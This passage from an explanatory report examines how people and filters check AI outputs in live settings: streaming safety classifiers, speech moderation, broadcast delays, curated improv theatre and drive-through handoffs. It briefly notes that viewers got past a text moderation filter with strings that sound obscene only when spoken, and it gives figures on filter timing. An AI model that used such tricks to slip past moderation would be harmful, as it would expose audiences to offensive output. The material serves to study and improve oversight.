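A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most chat services display each one as it comes. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this creates for filters built to check complete answers. The deployer must either hold the answer until the check is done, which makes the user wait, or display text that may turn out to be unsafe.

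A filter trained on complete answers can stop many harmless ones when it is run on unfinished text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on complete answers and then ran it after every token. It caught 98% of harmful answers but also stopped 37% of harmless ones. The researchers then trained a model of the same size with labels on individual words, so that it learned to work with incomplete text. That model caught 97% of harmful answers, after seeing 18% of the answer on average, and stopped only about 2% of harmless ones. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so results on a deployer's own material would probably be worse.

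Even at 18%, the audience could already have read 36 words of a 200-word answer. Li and colleagues' filter stops an answer once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens, so how soon it stops the answer depends partly on that number. As they raised the number from one to ten, the share of stopped answers that were actually harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for children's services and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people.

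The streaming filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row. To test its timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the filter's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of them. Its accuracy scores were about two points lower than those of a sister model that reads whole answers, which seems a small loss in exchange for being able to stop an answer midway.

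Kavumba and colleagues tried to flag unsafe answers earlier by predicting how a partial answer will continue. Their example is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains nothing dangerous yet. For each partial answer in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each, scored all sixteen for harm with another guard model, and trained their filter to predict the average score. On the same 813 answers, the largest version of the filter flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of harmless test answers chosen to resemble unsafe ones. Training the filter on the worst continuation's score instead of the average raised on-time flags to 95.1% and false flags to 6.8%.

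A filter counts as "on time" even if it steps in at the last word of the unsafe sentence. If each word is displayed immediately, the audience may have read nearly all of that sentence by then. Holding each sentence until it is complete keeps the audience from seeing any of it. The unsafe sentence came first in 91% of the test answers, so showing the opening immediately and holding only what follows would help little.

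Holding a sentence adds little delay when only software checks it. The filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed needed 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than a small language model takes to produce one token. A person can't work that fast or judge a sentence from its first three words, so a human moderator has to review whole sentences or longer passages. The utilisation formula then applies to sentences as it does to ships.

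The alternative is to display answers immediately, check them afterwards and withdraw them if necessary. Li and colleagues point out that by the time such a service withdraws harmful text, it has already shown it. Fast readers have finished the sentence, somebody may have photographed it, and removing text from a public screen draws attention to it. False alarms are also more disruptive, because a good answer breaks off or disappears while people are reading it.

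Some systems revise a flagged answer instead of ending it. *Qwen3Guard* describes combining a filter with a method that returns to an earlier point in the answer after a flag and generates a different continuation. The audience notices only a pause if the deployer has held the text back, but otherwise sees the text change on screen.

### Speech

A deployer has to finish checking speech before it plays, because it can't be taken back afterwards. Fortunately, speech is slower than reading. Suppose, in another invented example, that a talking sea captain in the museum speaks sentences lasting about 6 seconds, and the moderator reads each one in 4. The visitor waits 4 extra seconds for the first sentence. While the captain speaks it, the moderator reads the second, so there are no further gaps as long as the model writes faster than the voice speaks. The moderator is busy two-thirds of the time,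 so they can't also review a second captain.

*Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that releases speech in this way without a human operator. Ottilie is an animated sales host on the livestreaming site Twitch, and Chen founded the company that runs it. In the first test broadcast, viewers waited about 40 seconds for a spoken answer to a chat message. Chen cut that to about 10 seconds, mainly by using Twitch's low-latency mode, limiting replies to 100 tokens, and sending each sentence to the voice as soon as it was complete. The host keeps talking about its product while the model writes, then reads the viewer's message aloud when the reply is ready, so the audience hears a change of subject instead of silence. A deployer could fill the time in the same way to give a human moderator several seconds to read the reply.

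Some strings of letters mean nothing on the page but are obscene when spoken, and several accounts sent such strings on the first night. Chen replayed three of them through Twitch's own filter at its strictest setting, and it held none because it works on the written meaning. Chen then added one filter for incoming messages and another for everything the host might say, including viewers' names and the prepared lines. Chen doesn't report a catch rate for these filters, and the first attempt at matching short swear words also removed ordinary messages containing the word "join". A moderator reading silently could miss the same strings, so anyone who reviews text for a synthetic voice should sound out unfamiliar words.

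Other problems can only be heard in the audio. Many systems check a transcript, and *Protect* (2025) notes that a transcript loses tone of voice, emotion and background noise. *AudioGuard* (2026) adds imitated voices, harmful sound effects, and words that become harmful because of who seems to be saying them, such as a child. But listening to a 6-second clip at normal speed takes 6 seconds, so a moderator who listened to each of the captain's sentences would be at 100% utilisation, with no time left to decide anything. If a character has one fixed voice, staff can test the voice thoroughly before opening and then review only the words. This doesn't work for a system that imitates visitors' voices or generates its own sound effects.

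Captions need the same delay as the voice. In an early version of Ottilie, they appeared when the system created the audio, more than ten seconds ahead of the speech. A moderator who cut the voice would have stopped a sentence that the audience had already read.

### The broadcast delay

Radio and television stations have dealt with live speech for decades. A station that puts callers on air can store the programme and transmit it several seconds later. If a caller swears, the producer presses a "dump" button, which deletes the stored seconds and jumps to the live studio. The equipment then rebuilds the delay by stretching the next few minutes of sound too slightly for most listeners to notice.

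This delay works well on radio because the host and the caller hear each other immediately and only the listeners hear them late. A theatre that streams an AI-assisted show could do the same, with the actors and the model working in real time and viewers at home seeing the show ten seconds later. A delay would not help with the harbour wall, because the girl who drew the steamer is also part of the audience. On Ottilie's channel, where viewers type questions and wait for the answers, every second of delay would lengthen the conversation.

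A held output stays off the screen until the moderator approves it, while a delayed broadcast goes out unless the producer stops it. A delay can't create a queue, because ten seconds of programme always take ten seconds to pass, but a lapse of attention is enough to let something through. Fox News blamed human error after it showed a man shooting himself at the end of a car chase in September 2012, even though the helicopter pictures were on a five-second delay.

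The delay has to be long enough for something to become recognisably bad, for the producer to notice, and for the producer to press the button. A few seconds may be enough to catch an obscenity, but that is not enough to catch a wrong date, which the producer would have to look up. A delay therefore works far better against harmful outputs than against false ones.

### When the moderator does not answer in time

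A deployer that holds outputs for review needs a rule for the ones that the moderator does not reach in time. The system can release an overdue output, keep holding it, or show a fallback. Suppose the theatre in the earlier example set a firm limit of two minutes for each image. Generation would take 60 seconds, leaving 60 seconds for review. One moderator could review 15 of the 33 images in that time, leaving 18 unreviewed. Two moderators would leave 3 unreviewed, and three would review them all.

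Releasing an output that has not been reviewed in time keeps the show moving and gives most people what they made, since most outputs are fine. This makes sense when a bad output would do little harm. When a bad output might be an extremist emblem, the museum's earlier figures support releasing the ships that the filter has not flagged and replacing the flagged ones, provided that the museum has good reason to trust those figures.

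Automatically releasing outputs that miss the review deadline creates two problems. First, moderators take longest over doubtful outputs, so an image that someone has opened but not approved is more likely to be bad than one that nobody has opened. The system should record which images the moderator has opened and show a fallback for any that are still undecided when time runs out. Second, automatic release rewards people who flood the queue. If 40 submissions overwhelm the moderator, a group of teenagers with phones can get an image onto the wall without review. Chen limits each viewer to one reply every 30 seconds to keep a few accounts from delaying everyone else, and a deployer that releases overdue outputs needs such a limit even more.

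Holding each output until a moderator has reviewed it is the safest rule for the audience as long as nobody is waiting. If a museum's bot posts a daily picture, an hour's delay does almost no harm. But in a conversation, an answer that arrives two minutes late interrupts a different topic, and reviewing old outputs takes time that the moderator could spend on new ones. Chen allows at most three waiting replies and takes the newest first, which keeps the host's answers relevant but leaves some viewers without an answer. That is normal in a busy chat, but the same rule would work poorly for a museum wall that shows visitors' drawings, because a child who drew a ship could wait there and never see it appear.

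A fallback avoids both the exposure and the silence, so it is usually the best rule where people are watching and a misfire could do real harm. But the girl who drew her grandfather's steamer gets a fishing boat that somebody else painted, and if 18 of 33 pairs get a fallback, the drawing scene has failed. The museum can soften the girl's disappointment by telling her that her ship is still on its way and showing it as soon as the moderator approves it. *Xanadu* used a fallback at an earlier stage. When the software couldn't interpret a sketch of a pose because it was too abstract, it picked a pose at random from a prepared library, so the audience still got a picture of their muse.

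A fallback that relies on the same model or network connection as the rest of the system can fail when it is needed. Ottilie has 195 prepared two-line segments for times when the model is busy or unavailable, enough that regular viewers would not soon hear a repeat. Chen also added a 45-second limit on any reply after noticing that a stalled model could silence the host indefinitely. When the graphics processor later ran out of memory during a live broadcast, one viewer's message went unanswered, but the host kept talking.

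## Choosing among outputs and editing them

If the model makes only one painting from a visitor's drawing of a ship and the moderator blocks it, the visitor has to wait again or accept a fallback. If the model makes three, the moderator can act as a curator, showing the best one and keeping the other two hidden. The audience still sees nothing until the moderator chooses, just as when a museum holds every output for approval.

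### What extra candidates are good for

Let q be the chance that a candidate is unfit to show. If candidates fail independently of each other, the chance that all n of them are unfit is

qⁿ.

If 30% of a model's captions are unusable (q = 0.3), the chance that all three candidates are unusable is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The curator would therefore have at least one usable caption about 97% of the time.

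The 2.7% is the chance that the curator has no good caption to pick, not the chance that the audience sees a bad one. Suppose the curator reads the captions in order and takes the first that looks acceptable, catching 90% of misfires and wrongly rejecting 5% of good captions. Each caption then has a 3% chance of being bad and getting through, and a 66.5% chance of being good and getting through. Bad captions therefore make up 3 / 69.5, or 4.3%, of those on the wall, whether the curator has three candidates or ten. Extra candidates only reduce how often the curator rejects everything and visitors see the fallback, from 30.5% with one candidate to 2.8% with three. A museum that wants to show fewer bad captions needs a better model or a more careful curator.

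This curator reads 1.4 captions on average before stopping. A curator who wants the best of three has to read all three, which at 4 seconds a caption takes 12 seconds instead of less than 6. The first acceptable caption is usually good enough for a museum label. A theatre curator has more reason to keep reading, because in comedy a harmless line that gets no laugh is close to a failure.

### Why candidates fail together

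Failures are rarely independent, because the model writes all three captions from the same input and the same instructions. If the software transcribes a visitor's "ferry" as "fairy", all three captions may be about a fairy. Suppose, for illustration, that the system gets the request right four times in five, and each caption then has a 15% chance of being unfit. When it gets the request wrong, the chance is 90%. The average is still 30%, but the chance that all three captions are unfit is

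0.8 × 0.15³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 15%,

more than five times the earlier figure. Ten candidates would still leave the curator with nothing 7% of the time. With independent failures, that would happen less than once in 100,000 requests. The simple formula is too optimistic whenever some requests are harder than others, since the hard ones account for nearly all the cases in which every candidate fails.

Taking each candidate from a different company's model may not avoid this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed substantially even on questions that both got wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two models had no publicly stated connection.

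Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If two candidates each fail with chance q and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with chance

q² + ρq(1 − q).

At q = 30% and ρ = 0.77, this is 25%, compared with 9% if failures were independent. The 25% is only a rough guide because forecasting errors vary in degree, while captions here either pass or fail.

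A benchmark on Colombian law gives the best argument for having a person choose among outputs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that missed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If errors were independent, even 15 models that were each wrong half the time would all miss the same question only about once in 33,000 questions.

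The right answer was among the models' candidate answers 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote picked it only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). A curator who knew Colombian law could do much better than the vote, but one who didn't might well be convinced when several models agreed on a wrong answer.

### GPT-3 as a narrator

The theatre company Improbotics has been refining this kind of selection on stage for years, and most of what is known about its methods comes from its own members. Two of its founders, Piotr Mirowski and Kory Mathewson, are improvisers and researchers. In *The Theater Stage as Laboratory*, Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson (2025) recall that in 2016 the pair began performing with a small robot that spoke lines from a language model. The comedy came from the human actor trying to justify whatever the robot said.

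By 2021 the company had put a person between the model and the audience. *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (Branch, Mirowski and Mathewson, 2021) describes two public performances in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, narrated a scene while actors performed it. An operator watched the actors and typed a short summary of each development. The software added the summary to the story so far and ran GPT-3 three times, producing three sets of suggestions of up to 100 characters each.

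Software then removed sentences containing words on a blocklist and checked the rest with the Perspective API, a service that scores text for hateful, inflammatory or sexual content. The operator could use any number of the remaining sentences, or none, in any order, and could cut or reword parts of them. The operator then read the result aloud from behind a television, while an animated robot on the screen copied their facial expressions.

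In one 12-minute scene with six actors, GPT-3 generated 455 sentences, or one every 1.6 seconds. The sentences were short, but reading them all would have taken much of the scene, and the operator was also typing, watching, speaking and animating the robot. The operator used only a small part of the output and chose when to interrupt the actors with it.

The operator caused some of the mistakes in the story. In a scene set in a pizzeria, the operator repeatedly typed "Sally" for a character called Sandra. The narration then included a Sally, so a male actor stepped in to play her, and the cast soon dropped the character. Branch and colleagues note that human error often produced the seemingly random new characters. The audience could enjoy this as a joke, but a wrong name in a museum caption would be a factual error.

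They also write that the arrangement transfers responsibility from the language model to the narrator, much as human improvisers are responsible for the stories they tell. This is fair insofar as the narrator could drop or change any sentence before saying it, but less fair when the narrator has only a second or two to notice a problem.

The company surveyed nine audience members and five performers. Six audience members were satisfied with the narration and two were dissatisfied. All five performers were satisfied with how the narration moved the story forward, though three slightly agreed that it mainly introduced absurd or random information. The company acknowledges that these samples are too small to support general conclusions.

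### Two screens at the Edinburgh Fringe

The company divided the job between two people for its run at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe. In most scenes, an actor known as the Cyborg received lines from the AI through an earpiece and performed them with the rest of the cast. *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 shows with 20 improvisers and more than 1,750 spectators.

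A microphone at the front of the stage fed speech recognition software, which missed gestures and tone of voice and could not tell who was speaking, so the operator supplied the missing information. The operator could type a character's name and lines of dialogue into one box, in case speech recognition failed, and the name of the AI's character and a description of the scene into another. Typing was too slow for improvised comedy, so the company added buttons for common instructions, such as a therapy scene or a sarcastic manner. A list below the buttons showed recognised speech, AI-generated lines and lines already chosen, each type in its own colour.

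The curator's tablet showed the latest recognised speech above a growing list of candidate lines. The curator could press buttons to jump to the newest line or request something "more punny" or "more snarky". When the curator chose a line, a synthetic voice read it into the Cyborg's earpiece. In one scene, for which the audience had suggested ketchup soup, the Cyborg met a boyfriend's parents. The curator sent three lines from a much longer list, and one of the three was "I can already tell where Paul gets his hospitality from".

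The candidates came from ChatGPT 3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, partly for variety and partly so that the show could continue if an online service went down. The tablet did not show which model had written each line. After adjusting for how many lines each model generated, Branch and colleagues found that lines from all three had a similar chance of being chosen.

They also found that curators did not consistently pick the most appropriate line. They consider this understandable, because the curator had to follow the scene while reading a constant stream of delayed text. The Cyborg often had to wait for an opening, so a line that suited the scene when the curator chose it could be out of place by the time the actor spoke. The study gives no rate for poor choices and doesn't say who judged which line was best.

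The performers' comments fit this explanation. One said that too many lines kept the scene from building and that the person with the tablet needed to select carefully. Another, who had chosen lines for the robot, kept pressing too soon and cutting off the other actors, because the robot spoke each line immediately. This performer was used to sending lines to the earpiece, where only the Cyborg heard them, and also worried about leaving a long gap. Because the cast was small, whoever was offstage had to take the tablet, so one improviser never got to watch from the side and think about the scene.

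A shorter list would probably have helped. In the ferry example, going from three candidates to ten lowers the chance that none is usable from 15% to 7%, but a curator who compares them all has more than three times as much to read. The software could show three candidates and hide the rest behind a button.

The company also projected a version of its interface during the shows, which helped the audience understand the system. Any projected version has to leave out the rejected candidates, or the audience can read what the curator meant to keep from them.

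### What the Edinburgh surveys measured

The company collected 21 responses from performers and 150 from spectators, or fewer than six spectators per show from an average audience of 67. All 150 spectators answered the opening questions, but the later ones averaged about 109 answers. The survey didn't ask for demographic details. Most respondents said they had come out of curiosity about robots or AI, so they may have been unusually favourable towards AI. Branch and colleagues offer the results for discussion and don't claim statistical significance.

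On a scale from 0 to 100, spectators gave the AI an average of 76 for seeming ignorant of the scenes and 33 for communicating naturally. They heard only the lines a curator had chosen, so these scores reflect the models, the curator and the delays together. A poor score could mean that the models wrote bad lines or that the curator missed the good ones. To separate the two, the company could have asked people to rate all the candidate lines at each point in a recorded scene.

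Respondents also chose one answer to describe how the show had changed their views. Being more excited about AI tools for creativity was chosen by 37%, and being more optimistic about robots as storytellers by 16%. In Reuters' *The promise and perils of AI in theatre* (2026), Mirowski called this the survey's main finding. But people who felt both ways had to pick one, so the gap may overstate the difference.

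### Choosing pictures

*Visual theatrical improvisation alongside Artificial Intelligence image generators* (Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson) describes Improbotics' use of image generators in 55 performances between 2021 and 2024. At first a single picture took about five minutes to generate, the length of a scene, so the company had no alternatives to choose from. It built the scene around the wait by having an actor play a painter, while the picture appeared gradually on an easel that could face away from the audience until the end.

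Newer models needed only 5 to 10 seconds to generate pictures, so one person could write prompts throughout the scene while another, the curator, looked at the results on a tablet and tapped the picture to project. In the company's "Movie Pitch" game, two directors describe a film to a producer and must explain each new picture as part of the film. The curator waits for a good comic moment to show a picture and can skip unsuitable ones.

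The performers said that over-sexualised images were the most common problem, followed by a lack of diversity in the people shown. Mirowski and colleagues give no counts for either problem. A curator may have few usable images to choose from, because a prompt that yields one sexualised picture is likely to yield several. The company therefore avoided prompts that it suspected would cause trouble and varied its descriptions of people.

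This kept some harmful pictures off the tablet as well as the stage. Curators protect the audience by looking at every candidate, so more candidates can expose them to more harmful pictures. The company considered whether its curators needed a detector to protect them from sexual or otherwise disturbing images. Such a detector could blur suspect thumbnails, and the curator would open one only if nothing else was usable. It would also blur some harmless pictures, but this would matter little because the curator would have several others to choose from.

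As the pictures improved, they became more predictable, and the company had to work to avoid merely illustrating what the actors said. Mirowski told Youngish Perspective's *IN CONVERSATION WITH* (2025) that the text suggestions also became blander after the company switched to public chatbots in 2023, which he blamed on their makers' efforts to make them safe. The curator's main difficulty in 2016 would have been finding a line that made sense, but in 2023 it was finding one worth saying. Using three chatbots would not help much with this if their makers had all trained them in the same way.

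### Who chooses in recent shows

In 2024 the company replaced the earpiece with augmented-reality glasses that displayed candidate lines, and let the Cyborg choose among them. Mirowski and colleagues say the actor has to read while trying to keep eye contact with stage partners. One reason to accept this extra work is speed, because Cyborg performers had struggled with delays and believed that audiences preferred a timely line to a better one that came late, although the company did not test this belief.

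The glasses also let actors read a whole line before they speak. With the earpiece, they sometimes began a sentence without knowing how it would end, so they could not vet it. Mirowski told A Youngish Perspective that in one 2024 scene, the actor Holly Mallett noticed that her lines looked like a song and began to sing them. But giving the choice to the actor removes the person who could watch the scene from outside it.

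The company's 2025 show, *RoboTales*, let the audience do some of the choosing. According to Kat Masterson's *Improbotics Interview* (2025), software analysed the improvised story and generated two ways to continue it, and the spectators voted on their phones. Voting cannot keep a bad option from the audience, because people have to see both options before they vote. If either might be harmful, someone has to approve both before they are shown.

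*Artificial Reality* is a 2026 parody of a reality television show in which AI replaces the contestants. According to Komedia (2026), the Brighton venue where it opened, four writers developed it in a writers' room, and the actors receive AI-generated lines through the glasses. Before the Edinburgh run, Mirowski told Reuters that the company was bringing in someone to run the AI full time, because every use of AI in its shows requires an extra human. That person could relieve the actors who had to take the tablet whenever they left the stage. The delay remained, at least on the night Bush (2026) saw the show for *Fringe Review*. Bush found the glasses funny partly because they were so slow, and reported that much of the other technology did not seem to work.

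In *The Human Music Show* (Mishra and Christou, 2026), spectators use their phones to bet on prompts, and a mock slot machine picks the winner. A model turns the winning prompt into music, which the audience hears briefly before the performers loop, cut and filter it. For the finale, spectators submit their own prompts, and the performers choose among them before the model generates anything.

When the audience hears the raw result, they learn what their bets produced, and a few seconds of ugly saxophone do no harm. The performers are stricter about the free prompts, where a spectator could type anything. Neither these musicians nor Improbotics has published how many bad outputs they caught by selecting.

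### Comparing the ways to correct an output

Sometimes the best candidate is nearly right, and the moderator has to decide whether to repair it. They can cut words, rewrite the text, generate another output, regenerate with more context, or substitute something prepared. The comparisons in the table are based on how each method works, not on a trial.

| Correction | Speed | Risk of a new error | Whose work the audience gets |
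|---|---|---|---|
| Cut words | A few seconds | The remaining words may mean something else | Mostly the model's |
| Rewrite | Slow beyond a few words | The moderator's own slips and gaps in knowledge | Partly or wholly the moderator's |
| Regenerate | Generation time plus another review | The same fault often returns | The model's |
| Add context, then regenerate | As above, plus typing | A mistake in the context can affect later outputs | The model's, with more human direction |
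| Substitute | Fast if the right item is easy to find | Low for harm, high for irrelevance | That of whoever prepared it |

Cutting is usually worth trying first. A moderator can remove the date from the steamer's caption in a moment, without knowing the right date. But cutting "is said to have" from a legend turns it into a statement of fact, so the moderator has to reread what is left.

Rewriting takes much longer. At 40 words a minute, a moderator needs more than 20 seconds to type a 15-word caption, which is enough time to review five other ships. Rewriting makes sense when only one word is wrong, or when the output will stay on display all afternoon.

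An experiment with a talking robot suggests that prepared replies can be slow too. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026), five novice operators held conversations with 25 people through a robot head. Each person had three five-minute conversations, one with each version of the controls. In one version, the operator read a transcript of the person's speech and pressed buttons for scripted replies. A second version added live sound. In the third, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely.

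The version with the transcript and buttons produced the longest silences. Letting operators speak freely produced the smoothest conversation, although they found it the most demanding. Both button screens also let operators type a custom reply, but the researchers told them to avoid long typing delays. The versions differed in what operators could see and hear and in how they replied, so the buttons may not be the main cause of the silences. Still, operators must understand what the other person has said before they can choose the right button. A deployer should keep the list of substitutes short and let the moderator hear the people in the room.

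Regenerating takes little effort, so moderators may be tempted to do it repeatedly. In the ferry example, after one bad caption, the chance that the next will also be bad rises from 30% to 60%, because a bad caption suggests that the system has misunderstood the request. After three bad captions in a row, the chance is 89%. By then the moderator should stop regenerating and tell the model that the visitor meant a boat, which lowers the chance to 15%.

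Adding context is therefore the best correction when several candidates share a fault, but moderators need to do it carefully. "Sally" caused so much confusion in the pizzeria because the operator had typed the name into the story that GPT-3 was continuing. Ready-made buttons, like those in Edinburgh, prevent typing errors in the instructions moderators use most often.

In a conversation, the moderator's corrections also have to reach the model. Suppose the museum's talking sea captain is about to give the wrong year for a shipwreck, and the moderator deletes it before the captain speaks. If the model's record of the conversation still contains the wrong year, the captain may use it in the next answer. The software should replace the original sentence in that record with the corrected one.

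How selection and editing affect authorship depends on what the deployer has promised. If a theatre tells its audience that an AI is improvising, that remains roughly true when a curator picks among the model's lines, since every word still comes from the model, but not when the curator rewrites the punchlines. Selection can still make the model seem better than it is, because the audience hears one line and doesn't know about the twenty duller ones.

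At the harbour wall, the girl who drew the steamer also has a claim to the picture. Using a substitute ship removes her contribution entirely, and even a well-painted candidate may lose the lopsided funnel she cared about. The moderator could discard the unsuitable ships and let her choose from the rest.

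## Handing the conversation to a person

Editing a sentence fixes only one output. When the model has misinterpreted the whole conversation, its next output will probably be wrong too, and the best fix may be a takeover, in which a person answers in place of the model. Takeovers are well documented at drive-through restaurants, many of which now use a synthetic voice to greet the driver, take the order and read it back, with an employee stepping in when something goes wrong.

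### What calls the person in

The software can alert an employee when it has little confidence in what it heard. Similarly, in the Hi Auto system at Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken, an employee finishes the order when a customer asks something the system doesn't understand, according to Intel's *Lee’s Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru*. But these triggers don't alert anyone when the system is confident and wrong. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) quotes one of the company's mystery shoppers, who wanted chili instead of fries with a combo meal. The system apparently defaulted to fries, and the shopper paid for an extra side.

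Other triggers don't depend on the model's confidence. A deployer can list subjects that always go to a person, such as allergies and refunds, and can limit what the model may accept. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) describes internet videos of the chain's system accepting orders such as 18,000 cups of water. A limit of twenty drinks would have sent that order to an employee.

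Repeated failure is also a useful trigger for calling an employee. Nearly three in ten of Intouch Insight's shoppers in 2026 had to repeat part of their order, so calling an employee at every repetition would interrupt many orders that were about to succeed. Waiting until the driver has to repeat the same item a second time seems more practical.

Customers should get a person immediately if they ask for one or are plainly arguing with the machine. Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025) quotes a shopper whose changes the system kept refusing until the staff "eventually answered". Another had to speak up after the system added five salads. Employees stepped in on 26 of the 120 visits in that study, and 42% of the shoppers who experienced a handoff blamed glitches. In its annual study, Intouch Insight (2025) found that employees most often stepped in because the system could not handle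 a customisation, a question or an unavailable item.

### From the model to the person and back

The employee needs to see the order so far, the driver's last few words and the reason for the call. They should also hear the driver. In the robot-head experiment described earlier, operators who worked from a transcript and scripted buttons left the longest silences.

By the time the employee presses the button, the model may have written its next sentence, queued the audio and started sending the order to the till. The software should cancel all of this, not just mute the loudspeaker, and discard anything the model produces afterwards. Otherwise the driver may hear two voices, or the kitchen may cook an order that the employee is still changing. The simplest safeguard is to let only one party at a time speak or edit the order, and to have the button transfer control of both.

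In a drive-through, the employee can finish the order and let the model start fresh with the next car. A longer conversation may need to go back to the model midway. The model should wait until the person hands the conversation back, since a pause may only mean the person is looking something up. Before the model speaks again, the software should update the model's record of the conversation with whatever the person and the customer agreed. If the same trigger fires again soon afterwards, the person should take the conversation back and keep it.

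In some takeovers, the worker types replies that the customer hears in the same synthetic voice as before, without being told that a person has stepped in. This avoids an awkward change of speaker but makes it easy for a company to overstate what its software can do.

### The people behind Presto Voice

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold a drive-through system called Presto Voice. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, an order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued against the company in January 2025, explains how the system worked. In the version that Presto developed itself and began installing in September 2022, software turned the driver's speech into text. Workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere read the text and entered the order, and software turned the confirmation back into speech. The system could not process any order without these workers.

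In June 2023 Presto began to pilot a version that could complete some orders alone. Until at least December, workers still entered about 70% of the orders it took.

Presto, however, had told investors in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023 that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but these counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Several executives raised concerns at the time, and one objected in January 2023 that the company was not disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". According to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, Presto was still saying in August 2023 that it took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

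Presto corrected the record after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It later settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC took the company's financial condition into account and ordered it not to commit further violations.

Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), one of the corrective filings, reported an average non-intervention rate of 85%. Even with off-site workers entering most orders, restaurant staff had to take over about 15% of all orders. People also supervised the orders that the pilot version entered by itself and were ready to correct them.

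By March 2024 the newest version of Presto's own technology could enter 46% of its orders without a worker, according to Presto Automation's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2024). But only 55 of the 163 restaurants using that technology had the newest version. If all 163 were equally busy, workers were still entering about 84% of the orders. Presto also listed the number of human agents as a financial risk in the report. It later announced a version called Pure AI, which sent failed orders directly to restaurant staff. Investors have since bought the company's assets and continue the business privately as Presto Phoenix, according to Presto Automation (2025).

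Having people enter orders was acceptable and probably made the orders more accurate. The company was at fault for how it described the arrangement. Its original product is better understood as a remote order-taking service that used speech recognition.

### Drive-through ordering in 2026

Several big chains have since committed to voice ordering. Taco Bell uses it at more than 890 drive-throughs in 38 states, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). The system at Checkers & Rally's has taken more than 11 million orders this year, and PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that orders needing the crew's help have halved since January. McDonald's will start installing a system called ArchIQ in its US restaurants in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Chick-fil-A is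 keeping human order-takers, according to Sataua's *Who’s taking your fast food order?* (2026). Across the industry, only 6% of restaurants use AI for customer orders, according to a survey covered by Restaurant Dive (2026).

Published takeover rates are hard to compare because companies count different things. Hi Auto's *The Drive-Thru AI Order Taker* gives a completion rate of 93%, the share of orders that reach the till "without staff intervention". That could include orders that off-site workers helped with. Presto licensed Hi Auto's system in 2021, and the SEC found that Presto's executives understood it to have some support from human agents. A McDonald's franchise owner testing ArchIQ wrote that 90% of orders had needed no human escalation, according to Verdict Foodservice. The startup Arc claims to get more than 95% of orders right unaided. Its definition is the most useful because,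 as Fortune (2026) describes it, an order counts only if nobody helped and the food matched what the customer asked for.

Mystery shoppers are more independent, but they notice only the takeovers they can hear. In June and July 2026, Intouch Insight's shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The system took at least part of the order on 92 visits and finished it on 77, or 84% of the 92. PYMNTS cites *QSR Magazine* as reporting that only 40% of orders at the same three chains were completed without an employee. Different definitions of help might explain some of the gap, but it is too large for a deployer to base staffing on either number.

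A low takeover rate can also mean that the system fails to detect its own mistakes. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* breaks down the January 2025 visits by chain and presents Bojangles, which uses Hi Auto, as the most mature. Employees there stepped in on 3% of visits, against 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. But Intouch Insight's own report shows that Bojangles got 78% of orders right, against 93% at Taco Bell and 80% at Wendy's. With 40 visits to each chain, these differences could partly be due to chance. Still, a deployer that rewarded its supplier for fewer takeovers might get more wrong orders.

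### Customer-service chat

Customer-service figures have a similar weakness. Salesforce, which sells business software, said in early 2025 that the AI agent on its help site had handled 380,000 conversations, resolving 84% of them and passing 2% to a person. If both figures cover the same conversations, about 14%, or 53,000, ended with neither a solution nor a handoff. Some of those customers may have found the answer elsewhere, while others may have needed a person and given up.

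The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and satisfying customers as well as its human staff did. In 2025 its chief executive said too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. A deployer can check for lower quality by counting the customers who return with the same issue within a week, whether or not they spoke to a person the first time.

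### Why it is hard to join late

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People tend to lose it when automation does the work for them. In a 1995 experiment by the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from software, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation were slower to make the next decisions than those who had worked by hand. They could still perceive the facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from active work to passive watching.

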